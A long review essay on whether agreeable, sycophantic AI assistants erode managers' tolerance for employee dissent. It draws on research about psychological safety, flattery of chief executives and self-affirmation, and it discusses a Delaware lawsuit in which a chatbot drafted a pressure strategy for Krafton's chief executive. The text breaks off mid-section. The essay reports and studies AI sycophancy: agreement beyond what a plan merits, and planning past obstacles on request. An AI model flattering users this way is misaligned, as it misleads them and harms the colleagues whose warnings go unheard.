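# Whether agreeable AI assistants erode tolerance for disagreement inside teams

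## What dissent does for a team and what discourages it

AI assistants built on large language models tend to side with the people who use them. Researchers call this sycophancy when the agreement, flattery or validation is more than the case merits. Managers who consult an assistant every day may therefore hear "yes" more often than their plans deserve. The worry is that they become worse at asking for, hearing and acting on objections from their staff. Whether this happens is a question that connects recent research on language models with a much older literature on why employees speak up or keep quiet.

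Suppose a purchasing manager wants to move the firm's packaging contract to a cheaper supplier, Alder. One evening the manager describes the plan to an AI assistant and asks for an opinion, and the assistant replies that the plan is sound. The next morning the manager presents it to the team, and a buyer objects that Alder missed several deliveries to her previous employer. The manager answers curtly and moves on to the next item.

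Managers gave curt answers long before they had assistants, so the story alone proves nothing. For the assistant to have harmed the team, five things must happen in turn:

1. The assistant agrees with the manager more than the plan merits.
2. The manager grows surer of the plan, or comes to expect agreement in general.
3. The manager receives the buyer's objection worse than before.
4. The buyer and her colleagues notice, and stop objecting.
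5. The team's decisions suffer.

The chain can break at any step. A manager can be very sure of a plan and still listen to a warning, a team can recover from one bad morning, and silence does no harm when the objection would have been mistaken. The manager's two changes also happen at different speeds. Growing surer of one plan takes an evening, while coming to expect agreement from people as well as from software would presumably take weeks or months of use, which a laboratory session can hardly reproduce. No study so far follows the same teams through all five steps, so the available evidence covers only parts of the chain.

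A single endorsement is not enough to identify sycophancy, because an assistant that endorses the plan is right if Alder really is the best supplier. Researchers can test for sycophancy by putting the same question to a model on behalf of users with opposite opinions and checking whether the answer changes with the user.

### Why an objection is a risk

Scholars of organisations call the buyer's remark employee voice, which means speaking up at work in order to improve something. Promotive voice means offering an idea, and prohibitive voice means raising a concern. The buyer's warning about deliveries was prohibitive, but a proposal to split the order between two suppliers would have been promotive. Listeners tend to take warnings less well. According to a research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2013), they more readily recognise the good intention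 behind a suggestion, whereas a warning can make them defensive and be mistaken for complaining or cynicism. MacMillan et al. (2020) describe prohibitive voice as something employees consider particularly risky and may suppress unless they feel confident that it will not be held against them.

Edmondson (1999) describes two risks of speaking up in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. A person who admits an error or asks for help may look incompetent, and may also make a poor impression on whoever decides about promotions, raises and project assignments. A buyer who objects to the boss's plan takes both risks immediately and alone. The benefit goes to the firm, and it becomes visible only months later, when the deliveries arrive on time or don't.

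Some teams still talk openly, and they have what Edmondson calls psychological safety, a shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks, such as objecting or admitting an error, without being punished. She measured it by asking team members to rate seven statements on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". One is "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you", and agreeing with it lowers the team's score. Another is "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues". The other five cover taking risks, rejecting people for being different, asking for help, undermining one another's efforts, and whether the team values each member's skills. None of the seven mentions the manager, so a falling score would show that a team had grown warier but not whose conduct was responsible.

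Researchers who compare groups on scales like this one often report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. For example, if people who used an agreeable assistant average 4.3 on a seven-point scale, people who used a neutral one average 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2, which is conventionally called small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

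Edmondson found that, among 51 teams at a manufacturing company, those with higher psychological safety scores did more of what she called learning behaviour, which includes seeking feedback, talking about errors and speaking up to test assumptions. She surveyed the teams at one point in time, so she could not establish which caused which. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 112 studies of software teams, still uses essentially the same definition. It lists leadership both among the conditions that shape the effects of psychological safety and among the recurring barriers. It also found that the literature recommends many practices but offers limited evidence on whether they work and last.

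Safety seems to matter most for remarks like the buyer's. Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh surveyed 239 employees in China and their supervisors, and compared three motives for speaking up: psychological safety, a felt obligation to bring about constructive change, and the employee's sense of their own worth to the organisation. All three were associated with more voice of both kinds. But safety was the strongest predictor of prohibitive voice, while felt obligation strongly predicted promotive voice, as HKUST reported. Safety was also more strongly associated with both kinds of voice among employees who felt that obligation. If the pattern carries over to teams whose managers lean on an assistant, people who felt less safe would stop giving warnings before they stopped offering ideas. A manager might keep receiving plenty of suggestions and wrongly conclude that everyone still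 speaks freely. However, this is an inference from a single-country survey that did not concern AI.

A team comes to believe that objecting is safe mostly by watching what happens to people who do it. In an earlier study of hospital teams, a nurse told Edmondson that the drugs were so toxic that people were never afraid to report a mistake to the nurse manager. A nurse on another team in the same hospital told her, "You get put on trial!" Edmondson argued that such beliefs grow out of shared experience, including how others respond to one's own mistakes and those of teammates. When a manager answers one person curtly, others in the room with doubts of their own therefore learn what could happen if they voice them.

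Edmondson also proposed a loop in which safety makes people willing to take a risk, and a risk that goes unpunished makes the team feel safer still. By the same logic, each rebuff would make the next objection less likely. The loop is plausible, and it is why the manager's reaction matters so much in the argument about assistants. But Edmondson noted that her data could not show whether such spirals exist. She also doubted that a laboratory study could, because beliefs about how colleagues will react form over time, among people for whom the consequences matter.

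### What a team loses when nobody objects

A small example helps show the value of dissent, meaning open disagreement with a superior or with most of the group. A purchasing manager, a buyer and a warehouse head must choose among three suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Fifteen equally important facts bear on the choice. All three people know six of them, and each person also knows three that the others do not. Only the buyer knows about Alder's missed deliveries, only the warehouse head knows that Alder's boxes do not fit the racks, and only the manager knows that Alder charges a penalty for ending the contract early. The facts about Birch and Cedar are divided in a similar way.

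| Supplier | Facts everyone has | Facts only one person has | What each person sees | All facts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 for | 3 against | 3 for, 1 against (+2) | 3 for, 3 against (0) |
| Birch | 2 for | 3 against | 2 for, 1 against (+1) | 2 for, 3 against (−1) |
| Cedar | 1 against | 3 for | 1 for, 1 against (0) | 3 for, 1 against (+2) |

Each person honestly weighs the facts they have and ranks Alder first and Cedar last, but Cedar ranks first when all the facts are combined. A vote before the discussion would be unanimous and wrong, even though nobody had reasoned badly. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

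The example also shows a limit of the assistant that has little to do with flattery. If the manager types in the nine facts they know, the correct reply is Alder. Even an assistant with no sycophancy would endorse the plan, unless it could also search company records that happened to contain the other six facts, or asked what colleagues might know. The manager may count this as a second opinion, but it rests on the same information as the first. The two people who have yet to speak know the facts that would overturn it.

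Groups often miss the best option when the facts that favour it are scattered among their members, an arrangement called a hidden profile. In a 1985 study by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the facts formed a hidden profile. Researchers have since given two reasons. First, groups often bargain over members' initial preferences instead of discussing the facts. Second, when they do discuss facts, anyone can mention what everyone knows, but a private fact comes up only if the one person who knows it raises it. People also bring up facts that support their own favourite more often than facts that count against it.

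Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but in their experiment it did not. Of the groups meant to disagree, 12% solved the problem, compared with 24% of the groups meant to agree. They had tried to create conflicting preferences by giving members conflicting information, which by a later count worked as intended in at most 15 of 57 groups. Twenty years later, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tried again with a better design in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asking people what they preferred before putting them into groups.

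Groups of three students in Munich had to choose a long-haul pilot for an airline from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student saw only some of these attributes, selected so that C looked mediocre and the others looked better. The researchers told the groups that members held some unique information and that one candidate was clearly the best, and they required a unanimous choice. For comparison, 19 groups received all the facts at the start, and all of them chose C.

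When all three members began by favouring the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the right one, C. When members disagreed but all of them were wrong, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose C. When they disagreed and one member already favoured C, 26 of 42 groups (62%) did, although that member had no better information than the others. The success rate did not depend on whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

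The middle figure is the surprising one. A colleague who argues for Birch in the supplier problem is wrong, but in making her case she is likely to bring out Alder's drawbacks, and somebody may then mention a point in Cedar's favour. The recordings from Munich fit this account. Groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, against 15 in the groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available facts against 54%. Their discussions were also less biased toward facts that everybody had or that supported the speaker's preference. In one unanimous group, the members named their favourite, found that they agreed, and stopped without exchanging any facts. A manager who judges an objection only by whether it proves correct will therefore undervalue it.

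Having one member on the right side gives a group a large and statistically solid advantage. The advantage of disagreement among people who are all wrong is smaller and less certain. Its p-value was 0.044, the probability of a gap at least that large if disagreement made no difference. One fewer success among the 46 groups would have pushed it past the customary limit of 0.05. About three quarters of those groups failed despite their disagreement. The researchers also couldn't assign people to groups fully at random, because they had to work with whatever preferences people formed.

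The experiment bears on the last step of the claim, from silence to worse decisions, under favourable conditions. The students knew that a correct answer existed. They had no boss in the room and no career at stake, so those who disagreed had little reason to hide it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues remarked that disagreement is useless if nobody expresses it. They cited an earlier study in which groups decided better under a participative leader than under a directive one when the leader's own information favoured a poor option. The purchasing manager is in that position. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspected that directive leaders discourage people from voicing disagreement, but the earlier study had not examined this directly.

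Disagreement lengthens meetings, and in natural groups it can lower cohesion and lead people to disengage from the task or from each other. A manager who cuts an argument short sometimes saves time that the decision did not need.

### Tolerance, good manners and quiet meetings

For the claim about assistants, tolerance for disagreement means conduct, specifically how readily a manager or team asks for objections, hears them without penalty and lets them change a decision. Psychologists have also used the phrase for a personal taste for argument. The questionnaire of Teven, Richmond and McCroskey (1998), in *Tolerance for Disagreement Scale (TFD)*, measures that taste with fifteen statements such as "I enjoy disagreeing with others", and treats scores above 46 as high and below 32 as low. A person may dislike arguing but still run meetings in which objections count, or enjoy it and shut down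 every junior who tries. Receptiveness to opposing views is closer to the conduct at issue. Julia Minson and Frances Chen define it, in the Shorenstein Center's *New study on receptiveness to opposing views*, as a willingness to seek out contrary opinions and weigh them fairly impartially. This definition covers how people hear objections, but not whether employees are penalized for raising them.

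A manager's politeness is a poor guide to whether they tolerate disagreement. One manager might thank the buyer warmly and never look at Alder's delivery record, while another says "I doubt it, show me the figures", then reads them and drops the plan. Only the second has tolerated disagreement, though a blunt manner can do harm too. Bård Fyhn, a researcher at the Norwegian School of Economics interviewed in *Years together don't make speaking up easier* (Halvorsen, 2026), warns that candour without respect rarely builds safety. Managers can also tolerate disagreement without giving way to it. Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey argue, in the article behind the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety*, that leaders should consider everyone's input but need not agree with it when they decide.

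Quiet meetings are even more misleading. Halvorsen describes a Monday meeting where everyone nods along with the boss, then murmurs by the coffee machine that this will never work and someone should have said so. Social psychologists call the nodding compliance, which means agreeing in public while disagreeing in private. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, note that it arises from rank as well as from numbers, as when one junior member deliberates with several seniors. It can happen in close-knit teams too, since cohesion can make people less willing to challenge each other. So if arguments became rarer in a firm after its managers started using AI assistants, it would be hard to tell from that alone whether the managers were bringing better plans or their staff had given up objecting.

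Psychological safety is the easiest of these ideas to confuse with tolerance, because each reinforces the other. But safety is a belief the team holds about how disagreement will be received, while tolerance is how the manager actually responds, and the belief can lag well behind the behavior. In one of the factory teams that Edmondson studied, members still compared present conditions with those under an earlier leader. A new manager who welcomes objections from the first day may hear none for months because of how a predecessor behaved. By the same reasoning, a manager who has recently started to brush objections aside may keep hearing them for a while from people who have not noticed the change.

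## The view that constant agreement makes managers less willing to hear dissent

The view that AI assistants will erode tolerance for disagreement rests mostly on research on leaders, who have always heard more agreement than their plans deserve because the people around them want things from them. Praise and power both make leaders surer of themselves, and people who feel sure of themselves take less advice. An agreeable assistant would give an ordinary purchasing manager the level of agreement that only senior leaders used to get.

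Nearly all of this evidence predates language models. It concerns leaders flattered by other people, and covers the second and third steps in the chain, in which a leader becomes more certain and then less receptive to others' views. How far it applies to AI assistants depends on how closely they resemble human flatterers.

### What flattery did to chief executives

In January 2001, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, surveyed the heads of American companies with sales above $100 million. They asked how much flattery and "opinion conformity", meaning spoken agreement with the executive's opinions, these executives received. They also questioned 3,135 managers and directors who dealt with the executives. On average, these respondents admitted that in the past year they had overstated the chief executive's insight on a strategic issue 3.6 times and had agreed 3.3 times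 with a strategic opinion they did not fully share.

To measure overconfidence, the researchers asked the chief executives to compare their own strategic judgment and leadership with those of their peers. They then asked the people around each executive the same questions and subtracted their ratings from the executive's own. Among the 451 chief executives in the final sample, those who received more flattery and agreement tended to overrate themselves more. The correlation was 0.24, so flattery and agreement accounted for about 6% of the variation in overconfidence.

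The researchers then tracked changes in each company's spending on advertising, research, plant and overheads, in its debt, and in the range of businesses it ran. When a firm fell behind its competitors, an overconfident chief executive was less likely to change course. Firms that stuck to their strategy in this way tended to keep performing badly, and their boards were more likely to dismiss the chief executive. The researchers estimated that, at poorly performing firms, one standard deviation more flattery ultimately raised the likelihood of dismissal by 64%, for example from 10% to about 16%.

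The people around the chief executives privately rated the flattered ones no lower than the others, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise simply because weak leaders attract flatterers. The results also held when the researchers controlled for narcissism and, in a smaller group of 313, for the executives' overconfidence a year earlier. But the study was observational, so some unmeasured difference between the executives could explain part of the pattern.

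The most telling result on dissent, which the researchers reported almost in passing, is that flattered chief executives heard as much bad news from colleagues as other chief executives did. The researchers had asked how often colleagues brought them bad news about performance, competitors, the execution of the strategy or the mood of investors and other stakeholders. Flattered executives apparently received the warnings but did less about them, which is also a failure of tolerance.

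However, reporting bad news differs from dissent, because telling the boss that sales have fallen is safer than telling the boss that the strategy is to blame. In addition, most of the people who supplied the flattery and the news worked at other companies or sat on boards, where the chief executive could not easily punish them. The study therefore does not show whether subordinates of a flattered leader stop objecting.

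### Power, confidence and advice

Managers have some power before they start using an assistant, and power seems to have effects of its own. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), reports a survey of 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs. Participants rated their confidence in their own judgment and their power at work, such as their influence over pay and hiring. About four coworkers per participant rated how much that person considered colleagues' opinions and reconsidered decisions because of them.

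People with more power reported more confidence, and their coworkers rated them as taking less advice. Once the researchers included confidence in the analysis, power no longer had a clear link with advice-taking, which suggests that confidence explained much of the effect. But the effect was small. Both scales ran from one to six, and a person at the top of the power scale would score only about a quarter point lower on advice-taking than a person at the bottom. The simple correlation between power and advice-taking was −0.09, which could easily be chance. The link became clear only after the researchers controlled for gender, length of acquaintance and whether coworkers thought the person a good leader.

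They also used only ratings from peers and team members, excluding those from supervisors and direct reports. The results therefore leave out the people with the most to lose by objecting. In the ratings they used, openness to advice correlated strongly with a reputation as a good leader (0.57), so a manager who resists advice in order to look strong may be misjudging how colleagues will see it.

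In the laboratory, researchers can measure advice-taking directly. A participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and gives a final answer. The weight on advice is the share of the distance that the participant moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the purchasing manager expects Alder to save the firm $100,000 a year, the buyer says $60,000, and the manager settles on $90,000. The manager has moved $10,000 out of a possible $40,000, which gives a weight of 0.25. A weight of zero means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of one means the manager adopted the buyer's figure. If the two are equally well informed, a weight of 0.5 is usually best, because their errors partly cancel.

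See and colleagues had 63 students estimate the tuition fees of seven American universities, then showed them the correct answers, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars and presented as another student's estimates. The average weight on advice was 0.45, and it fell by about 0.06 for each additional point on a seven-point scale of felt power. Students who felt more powerful were again more confident in their first answers. In two further experiments, the researchers induced a feeling of power instead of measuring it and found the same pattern. In the last one, participants who felt powerful also gave less accurate final answers.

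*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) tested whether powerful people listen even to experts. Students guessed the weight of people in photographs or the value of coins in a jar. Before seeing the advice, some wrote four or five sentences about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. The table shows how often each group ignored the advice completely.

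| Source of the advice | Ignored after recalling having power | Ignored after recalling being under someone's power |
|---|---|---|
| Coins: advisor without practice | 67.7% | 23.3% |
| Coins: advisor with ten practice rounds | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| Weights: average performer | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| Weights: performer in the top 5% | 56.0% | 6.7% |

Students who had recalled being powerless listened more to better advisors, while those who had recalled having power ignored good and mediocre advisors about equally. Tost and colleagues argued that powerful people compete with experts because experts threaten their standing. In the second weights experiment, students who felt powerful reported feeling more competitive when their advisor was an expert, and competitive students were more confident. In a final experiment, powerful participants gave more weight to experts' advice after the researchers had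 led them to feel cooperative toward their advisors. If this carries over to offices, the buyer's inside knowledge of Alder might make her objection harder for the manager to accept, unless the manager sees her as an ally.

These results need more caution than the others. In the coin experiment, the average weight on advice was 0.14 in one group and 0.63 in the other. That difference, a d of about 1.4, is very large for a few sentences of writing. Harvard also revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies, in other papers. The investigation did not concern this paper, but See and colleagues' smaller effects are safer to rely on.

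None of these experiments on power involved flattery. The argument about assistants combines a claim from Park and colleagues, that agreement makes people more confident, with one from See and colleagues, that confident people take less advice. A rough calculation suggests that the combined effect could be small. One standard deviation more flattery went with 0.24 standard deviations more overconfidence. One standard deviation more confidence went with 0.12 standard deviations less advice-taking at work, and 0.32 less in the tuition task. Multiplying these figures gives a drop in advice-taking of between 0.03 and 0.08 standard deviations, too small to notice in a meeting. The two teams measured different kinds of confidence in different people, so this is only a guide to the order of magnitude. Flattery may also affect managers in ways that don't depend on confidence. Its direct correlation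 with change of strategy among the chief executives was −0.29, much stronger than this calculation would suggest.

An advisor's guess about tuition fees is also much milder than dissent. No advisor in these experiments told a participant to their face that they were wrong, and no participant could punish the advisor for it. Ethan Burris studied a situation closer to an office in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012). He found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than employees who spoke up in support of it, and were less willing to back their ideas. Managers also saw the challengers as more threatening and less loyal. These managers had no AI assistants, so many managers already rate people lower for objecting. The worry is that daily agreement from software would make them do it more.

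### From the courtier to the assistant

The argument is that if agreement from people makes leaders overconfident, agreement from an assistant should too, and an assistant can supply far more of it. In Park and colleagues' survey, the average acquaintance overstated a chief executive's insight fewer than four times a year. A manager who tries out four ideas on an agreeable assistant could hear as many overstatements in an afternoon.

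Seeking agreement from people also brings obligations and risks. People tend to feel that they should return a compliment. Asking a colleague for reassurance reveals doubt, and the colleague may withhold it or remember the conversation if the plan fails. A manager who asks an assistant avoids all of this. The manager can ask privately, rephrase the question until the answer is more favourable, and arrive at the morning meeting with their mind made up. Colleagues at the meeting can't correct for this because they don't know it happened.

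The psychologist Anat Perry argues that people learn from social friction, the small disappointments and corrections of dealing with others who see things differently. Someone who constantly receives approving feedback misses some of those lessons, and may come to hear an honest human response as harsh because their sense of a normal response has shifted. To the purchasing manager, whose assistant opens every reply with praise, the buyer's remark about missed deliveries would sound blunter than the same remark would have a year earlier.

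Perry's argument matters because it does not depend on a manager's confidence in any particular plan. A manager might feel quite unsure about Alder and still resent the buyer's tone. Perry predicts that managers will slowly come to expect agreement, so even Cheng and colleagues' experiments on people whom an AI has validated test the argument only in part. For now it is a plausible hypothesis, but it is also plausible that reassurance makes managers more willing to hear dissent, since insecure managers are often the ones who react badly when employees speak up, and reassurance might calm them.

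The analogy is weakest when it comes to who gives the praise. Park and colleagues found that favourable press coverage was also associated with less change of strategy, but this link disappeared once they accounted for flattery from the executives' colleagues. They suggest that executives respect the judgment of fellow leaders more than that of journalists. Managers probably differ in how they regard an assistant. Its praise may have little effect on those who see it as they see a business magazine, but a considerable effect on those who see it as a well-read consultant.

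Someone who praises the boss usually wants something, such as a promotion or a recommendation for a board seat, and may not even like the boss. Westphal and other colleagues later studied managers who flattered their chief executive and then criticized the same person to journalists, as the Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned* reported. A leader who suspects that praise is self-interested or insincere can discount it. An AI assistant has no career to advance, so some users will trust it more, while others will reason that praise from a program that praises everyone's plans is no evidence that their own are good.

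People are poor at this kind of discounting, though, at least with human flatterers. Park and colleagues reviewed experiments in which people easily spotted flattery aimed at someone else but were much less suspicious when they were the target. A compliment prompts people to search their memories for past successes that confirm it. Flattery can have some influence even on people who suspect it is insincere. So a manager who says "I know it always agrees with me" may still be influenced by the assistant's agreement.

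Among poorly performing firms, flattery of the chief executive also held back strategic change more when it was more sophisticated. Skilled managers disguised their flattery, for instance by asking the chief executive for advice. An assistant's agreement often comes as analysis, with reasons, headings and one or two minor reservations, which may make it look like an independent judgment. However, none of these studies compared an assistant's agreement with disguised flattery.

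The effect of repeated praise on chief executives is harder to apply to managers who use AI assistants. People scrutinise a claim less when they have heard it from several sources, and a popular chief executive hears the same praise from many people. An assistant is a single source, however often a manager consults it. It is an open question whether managers come to count thirty agreeable conversations as thirty opinions or as one, and how well the analogy holds depends heavily on the answer.

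McDonald and Westphal (2003) proposed that when companies do badly, their chief executives seek more advice from friends and similar people at other firms, and less from acquaintances and people unlike themselves. In Park and colleagues' data, chief executives who sought advice from people outside their circle of friends, or with different professional backgrounds, made more changes to their strategy. An agreeable assistant would give chief executives another source of friendly advice when their company is doing badly, and the easiest one to reach.

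### Krafton's chief executive and ChatGPT

A Delaware lawsuit documents one such week in unusual detail. Krafton, a South Korean video game company, bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised the sellers up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue passed a threshold. It also agreed that the studio's two founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill, would keep control of operations and could be dismissed only for cause, such as intentional dishonesty. The account below comes from Vice Chancellor Will's (2026) opinion in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.*, which she wrote after a three-day trial in the Delaware Court of Chancery.

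In the spring of 2025 the studio was preparing to release an early version of its game Subnautica 2 in August. Krafton's finance team forecast that a successful release would trigger an extra payment of about $192 million, or $242 million in the best case. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the purchase and already thought the company had overpaid. He feared the payment would make him look like a "pushover". Some Krafton executives began to say the game was not ready.

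Others disagreed, and some told Kim so. Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, told him that the game was not in such bad shape and that this could become a point of dispute in litigation. On June 2 she warned him that Krafton would probably still owe the money even if it dismissed the studio's leaders for cause, and that a dismissal could bring a lawsuit and damage the company's reputation. Another employee, Thiago Oliveira, suspected that people were inventing excuses to avoid paying, but he wrote this to a colleague rather than to Kim.

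Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which first answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. He complained about this to Maria Park, and said Krafton had signed a contract under which it could "only be dragged around". She replied by sending him the clause that guaranteed the studio's leaders control over operations. She and the chatbot had given him much the same answer on the central question.

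Kim followed ChatGPT's suggestion to set up an internal task force, called Project X, to negotiate a deal on the payment or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if the negotiations failed, the chatbot produced a "no-deal" strategy, which he passed to his head of strategy, Richard Yoon. The document recommended that Krafton present the dispute to the public as a matter of quality and fans' trust, lock down the publishing rights and access to the game's code, prepare material for a legal defence, and combine pressure with incentives so that moderates in the studio would push for compromise.

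Krafton followed most of this over the next month. Without involving the studio, it posted a message to fans on the studio's website that falsely said the founders were considering an invitation to return to the game. It also blocked the studio from publishing on Steam, the main online store for its games. When talks stalled in late June, Yoon wrote to Kim that a takeover might be easier. Kim answered, "Set a date." On July 1 Krafton sent termination letters to all three leaders, giving their plan to release the game too early as the only reason.

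Krafton later dropped that reason in court. It argued instead that the founders had hidden their reduced roles and that all three men had downloaded company files. Will ruled in March 2026 that these justifications were pretexts and that Krafton had broken the contract. She reinstated Gill as chief executive of the studio with control over the game's release, and extended the period for earning the extra payment by 258 days. She left damages for a second phase. The two sides settled in mid-2026.

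Maria Park, a senior colleague, gave Kim a plain and accurate warning before he acted, and he proceeded anyway. The case illustrates the concern behind the first view, that a leader will hear an objection and use an assistant to press on. It also suggests that an assistant can reduce dissent in a way that has little to do with confidence. An executive who wants to carry out a doubtful plan normally needs other people to work out the details, and any of them may object. An assistant that will draft the strategy removes one of those opportunities to object.

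But the case does not show that an agreeable assistant caused any of this. Kim resented the payment and was considering dismissals before he turned to ChatGPT. Its first answer contradicted his hopes, so it was not sycophantic. It later gave him a strategy because he asked for one, which is different from telling him that his goal was wise. Stating an obstacle once and then planning a way past it when the user persists could be called a softer kind of agreeableness. A hired consultant might also have done this, though, and Kim had plenty of human help. Yoon encouraged the takeover, Krafton's lawyers wrote to the founders, and other executives supplied complaints about the game.

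We can't know how Kim would have acted without a chatbot. The trial also concerned a contract, so it did not examine whether Krafton's employees became more reluctant to object afterwards. Maria Park, for one, kept her seat on the studio's board when Krafton replaced the men it had dismissed. The best evidence of the chatbot's role would be the chat in which it first called the payment difficult to cancel, including what it told Kim next, but Kim deleted that chat along with other records.

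## The view that AI support makes people more open and employees bolder

Changhan Kim feared that the payment to the studio's sellers would make him look weak. Many managers resist objections because they similarly worry that criticism from a subordinate will expose them as unfit for the job. If that worry causes their intolerance, an assistant that reassures them might make them more willing to hear dissent. Employees may also speak up more with help from their own assistants.

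### Managers who doubt themselves

Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014), in *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, studied voice aversion, a manager's tendency to avoid, disparage or ignore what employees say when they speak up. They traced it to low managerial self-efficacy, a manager's doubt that they can meet the high expectations of the role. An employee's suggestion implies that the manager has missed something, and a manager who already feels inadequate may take it as confirmation.

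In a field study of 41 managers and 148 of their staff, managers who had more doubt about their own ability asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. To test whether the doubt causes the aversion to input, the researchers ran an experiment in which they led some participants in a manager's role to doubt their own ability. These participants asked for less input, gave lower ratings to an employee who spoke up, and were less willing to act on the employee's suggestion. Ego defensiveness, the urge to protect one's self-image, explained the effect.

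This evidence covers how managers receive objections and whether staff keep making them, the third and fourth steps of the chain. None of it involved AI. An experiment that creates doubt for half an hour also does not show that praise would remove a doubt someone has had for years.

See and colleagues measured a different kind of confidence, which may be why their finding that confident people take less advice seems to conflict with this result. They asked people how much they trusted their own judgment, while Fast, Burris and Bartel asked managers whether they felt equal to their job. A manager can be certain that Alder is the right supplier and still wonder whether they deserved the promotion. That may be the worst combination for the buyer, because her manager has both a fixed opinion and a strong motive to defend it. An assistant's effect therefore depends largely on whether it makes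 managers surer of their plans or more secure in their role.

An assistant could plausibly make managers more secure without flattering them. A newly promoted manager who has never read a supply contract can ask it for an explanation without the team knowing. If the manager gets better at the job and realises it, the buyer's objection becomes less threatening. This is the most convincing form of the argument, and it implies that the managers who doubt themselves most would improve most. But the benefit doesn't depend on sycophancy, since a blunt assistant could explain a contract just as well.

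### Why feeling worthy might open people to criticism

The case for praise itself rests on self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988. People want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and they base that view on many parts of their lives. When evidence threatens one part, they can attack the evidence, or they can restore the overall view by thinking about another part, which makes the evidence easier to accept. A manager who takes pride in shrewd deals has a reason to dismiss the buyer's warning about Alder. If the manager has just been reminded of being a good friend, being wrong about Alder threatens their self-image less.

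Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, tested this on American students with strong political opinions. In the first of three experiments, 72 supporters and opponents of the death penalty read an invented scientific report that contradicted their view. Beforehand, half wrote about a quality or value that mattered to them, such as their sense of humour, and the others listed what they had eaten in the past two days. The students who had written about themselves responded more favourably to the report and its authors. Their attitude to the death penalty moved slightly further than that of the others (1.74 points against 1.56 on a 13-point scale), but the difference was not reliable.

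The second experiment comes closer to a conversation with a flattering assistant. Eighty students took a test of how well they could read people in photographs. The experimenter told half of them, chosen by coin toss, that they had done extraordinarily well and scored in the top 5%. After reading the report on the death penalty, 61.9% of the flattered students moved at least two points towards the report's position on a seven-point scale, compared with 39.5% of those given no feedback. Praise seemed to make people more open to contrary evidence even when they hadn't earned it.

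In the third experiment, 64 students read a debate on abortion and then wrote about a value. On nine-point scales, those who wrote about a value important to them favoured the debater on their own side by 1.00 point, and the others by 1.74. Most of this difference came from the first group giving the debater on their own side lower ratings. They rated the opponent only a third of a point higher than the others did, a difference that could easily be chance. By analogy, an affirmed manager might examine the case for Alder more critically without thinking any better of the buyer who attacked it.

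Cohen and colleagues knew that earlier research had found that people with high self-esteem tended to be harder to persuade. But they argued that an affirmation differs from high self-esteem because it reminds people that their worth does not depend on the issue in dispute.

Later research suggests that the effect is small and unreliable. Epton, Harris and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Self-Affirmation on Health-Behavior Change*, combined many experiments and found that affirmed people were slightly more accepting of health warnings, with a d of 0.17. Hanselman, Rozek and colleagues (2017), in *New Evidence on Self-Affirmation Effects*, repeated a school writing exercise in a setting where it had previously improved pupils' results. They found no benefit, and could rule out one larger than a d of 0.10. Grades are only indirect evidence about dissent, but several research teams have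 also tested self-affirmation on political attitudes and beliefs and found little effect. The original experiments were small, and the main result of the second was only just statistically significant, so they probably overstate the effect.

### Praise for the person and praise for the plan

Even if self-affirmation works well, an agreeable assistant may not provide it. Cohen and colleagues deliberately affirmed students on matters unrelated to the dispute, such as their sense of humour when the dispute was about the death penalty. An agreeable assistant typically endorses the plan that the manager's staff may question.

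*The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment* (Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues, 2008) examined whether this difference matters by studying escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more money or effort into a failing decision. In two experiments, students invested $10 million of a company's research budget in one of two divisions, learned it had performed badly, and then divided another $20 million between the two. In one experiment, students who first reflected on a value important to them gave the failing division $8.6 million on average, while those who reflected on an unimportant one gave it $12.6 million. In the other, students with high self-esteem put less into the failing division than students with low self-esteem.

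The third experiment varied the subject of the praise. Eighty-four students played a senior manager at an investment bank and hired one of two candidates as a trader. Whichever one they picked then performed badly. Before reviewing the trader, some students heard that tests had placed them in the top 10% of their university for creativity, and others heard the same about their decision-making. The rest took no tests and received no praise. The researchers then asked how promotable the trader was, how much time the student would spend on training them, and how closely the two would work together. They combined the answers into one standardised score.

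| Praise before the review | Commitment to the failing trader |
|---|---|
| For creativity | −0.41 |
| None | −0.03 |
| For decision-making | +0.41 |

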